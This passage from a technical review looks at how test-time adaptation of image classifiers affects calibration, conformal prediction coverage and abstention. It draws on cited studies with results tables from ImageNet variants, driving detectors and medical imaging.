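Skipping images also improves calibration, mostly because fewer predictions get sharpened. The team averaged ECE over all possible skip rates, giving low rates more weight. For TPT, the average was 8.60% with their score and 8.77% with random skipping, so choosing the images well mattered little for calibration, though it mattered for accuracy. Skipping by confidence gave a worse ECE than random skipping, at 9.29%.

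Selective adaptation with TPT inflates confidence only on the adapted images, so an abstention threshold of 0.9 is stricter for the skipped images. Rescaling the adapted predictions to the zero-shot level would reduce this mismatch.

### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, for example 90%. Coverage has a different meaning here, namely how often the set contains the true class. In its simplest form, the method runs the model on labeled calibration examples and finds the value $q$ such that the model gives the true class a probability of at least $q$ in 90% of them (slightly more, to allow for the finite sample). For a new input, the set contains every class with a probability of at least $q$. The guarantee holds however badly calibrated the model is, as long as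 the calibration examples and the new inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Data from the same distribution, processed by the same model, satisfy this.

Distribution shift violates the condition, and so does changing the model after choosing $q$. Suppose $q$ is 0.08 and an image has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for cat, dog and fox, which are also the true frequencies for such images. If adaptation multiplies the logits by a growing factor, the set shrinks:

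| Factor | Probabilities | Prediction set | Contains the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | cat, dog, fox | 100% |
| 3 | 0.89, 0.11, 0.004 | cat, dog | 90% |
| 5 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.0001 | cat | 60% |

A user would take the one-class set as a sign of certainty.

In practice, adaptation also raises accuracy, which pushes coverage up. Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, measured the net effect for ETA, the entropy-minimizing method. They chose $q$ on labeled data from the original distribution to target 90% coverage. Each table entry gives the coverage and the average number of classes in the set. RXRX1 contains microscope images of cells, and FMOW contains satellite images. The last row is a stream of ImageNet-C images whose corruption gradually becomes more severe.

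| Dataset | Unadapted | ETA | ETA with sets widened by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 81%, 2.5 | 81%, 2.5 | 91%, 8.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 50%, 3.4 | 62%, 3.0 | 80%, 16.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 3%, 3.4 | 5%, 3.6 | 30%, 10.1 |
| RXRX1 | 84%, 81.8 | 87%, 100 | 93%, 177 |
| FMOW | 87%, 6.2 | 87%, 6.5 | 94%, 16.4 |
| ImageNet-C, changing stream | 59%, 3.1 | 69%, 2.9 | 88%, 22.4 |

Entropy minimization with ETA never lowered coverage compared with the unadapted model, but coverage fell short of 90% everywhere. On ImageNet-R, ETA made the prediction sets smaller, yet they still missed the true class 38% of the time. Kasa and colleagues object that set size is supposed to convey uncertainty, and ETA's sets stayed small whether coverage was good or bad.

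Their remedy, in the last column, multiplies every class probability by a factor that grows with the entropy of the model's predictions on the test data, so more classes reach $q$. It recovers most of the lost coverage but comes with no coverage guarantee. Adapting with ETA lowers this entropy, which shrinks the correction. That is right only if the model has become more accurate, as it had in the experiments. If a long run of Tent lowered entropy while accuracy fell, the sets would shrink when they should grow.

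Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, found a larger coverage shortfall in a model that adapted through a sequence of corruptions. With a 90% target, standard conformal prediction covered the true class 37% of the time when the calibration examples were held out of training and 54% when they came from the training set. In the held-out case, the prediction sets averaged 0.52 classes, so at least 48% of them were empty.

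Their correction measures how far the outputs on the test images have moved from those on a small labeled set of original data, using both the original and the adapted model, and loosens the threshold accordingly. Coverage rose to 86% in both cases, with average sets of eight or nine classes. Sets can become too large to use, though. With Tent on ImageNet-C and held-out calibration examples, the sets covered 87% of the images and contained 266 of the 1,000 classes on average. Large sets are appropriate here because Tent was wrong on almost two thirds of these images, but giving a person 266 candidates is in effect abstaining.

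A conformal guarantee can still hold after adaptation if the calibration examples go through the same process as the new input. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) showed this on nine tasks with tissue slides, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Adapting the models to a few labeled examples per class raised accuracy by 16.9 points on average, but using those same examples to choose the threshold breaks the guarantee because the model has already fitted them. The paper's method instead assigns each possible class to the new image in turn, adapts to the labeled examples and the new image together, and keeps the class in the prediction set if the new image's score is in line with the labeled examples' scores. This restored the guarantee and made the sets up to 27% more efficient than standard conformal prediction without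 adaptation.

The method uses labels and no entropy loss, but the same principle applies to TPT. Because TPT starts over for every image, it treats calibration images and new images identically, and a threshold chosen on its outputs would keep its guarantee on data from the same distribution. An online method such as Tent does not treat them identically, because the model that classifies the thousandth image differs from the one that classified the calibration set. For both methods, the calibration images must be labeled and come from the new conditions.

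### Evidence from medicine and driving

Papers on this subject often cite the danger to patients and road users as motivation. Fillioux and colleagues mention healthcare and autonomous driving, but their test photographs include flowers, pets and aircraft. Lyu and colleagues cite the same two fields and test on artificially corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet images. None of the studies discussed here measures diagnoses, referrals or driving decisions that people made using an adapted model's confidence, so they don't show that harm occurs in these settings.

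The closest measurement for driving is of calibration error, which *TeST* (2022) reports for object detectors adapted to new street scenes, using a version of ECE for detection.

| Shift | Tent | TTT | TeST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim10k to Cityscapes | 15.6 | 13.2 | 8.9 |
| Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.0 |
| Cityscapes to KITTI | 11.8 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Cityscapes to BDD100k | 10.2 | 9.6 | 8.3 |

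Tent was the worst calibrated of the three on every shift. TeST had the lowest error, although it also minimizes entropy while training a student network on a teacher's predictions. The comparison doesn't include an unadapted detector, so it doesn't show whether Tent made calibration worse. The driving test in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* adapts a model from clear to adverse conditions and measures only how accurately the model labels the parts of each image.

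In medicine, *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) studies how adaptation drifts toward predicting a few classes. The usual protection is to discard uncertain images, but the paper points out that this is wasteful because medical data are often scarce.

General research on medical abstention suggests that the simple cost rule could understate the harm. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical vision-language models, cites work by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues (2026) showing that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when the overall calibration error looks small. Suppose 950 of 1,000 scans show common conditions, on which the model is perfectly calibrated, and 50 show a rare one, on which it is 95% confident but right only half the time. The rare cases add at most 2.25 points to the ECE, but at a confidence threshold of 0.9 the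 system answers all 50 and gets 25 wrong.

The same paper cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. An abstention can therefore do more harm than taking up the time of the person who handles the case. If the true loss from an abstention were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.8, and abstaining on all 1,000 inputs in the worked case would give a total loss of 2,000.
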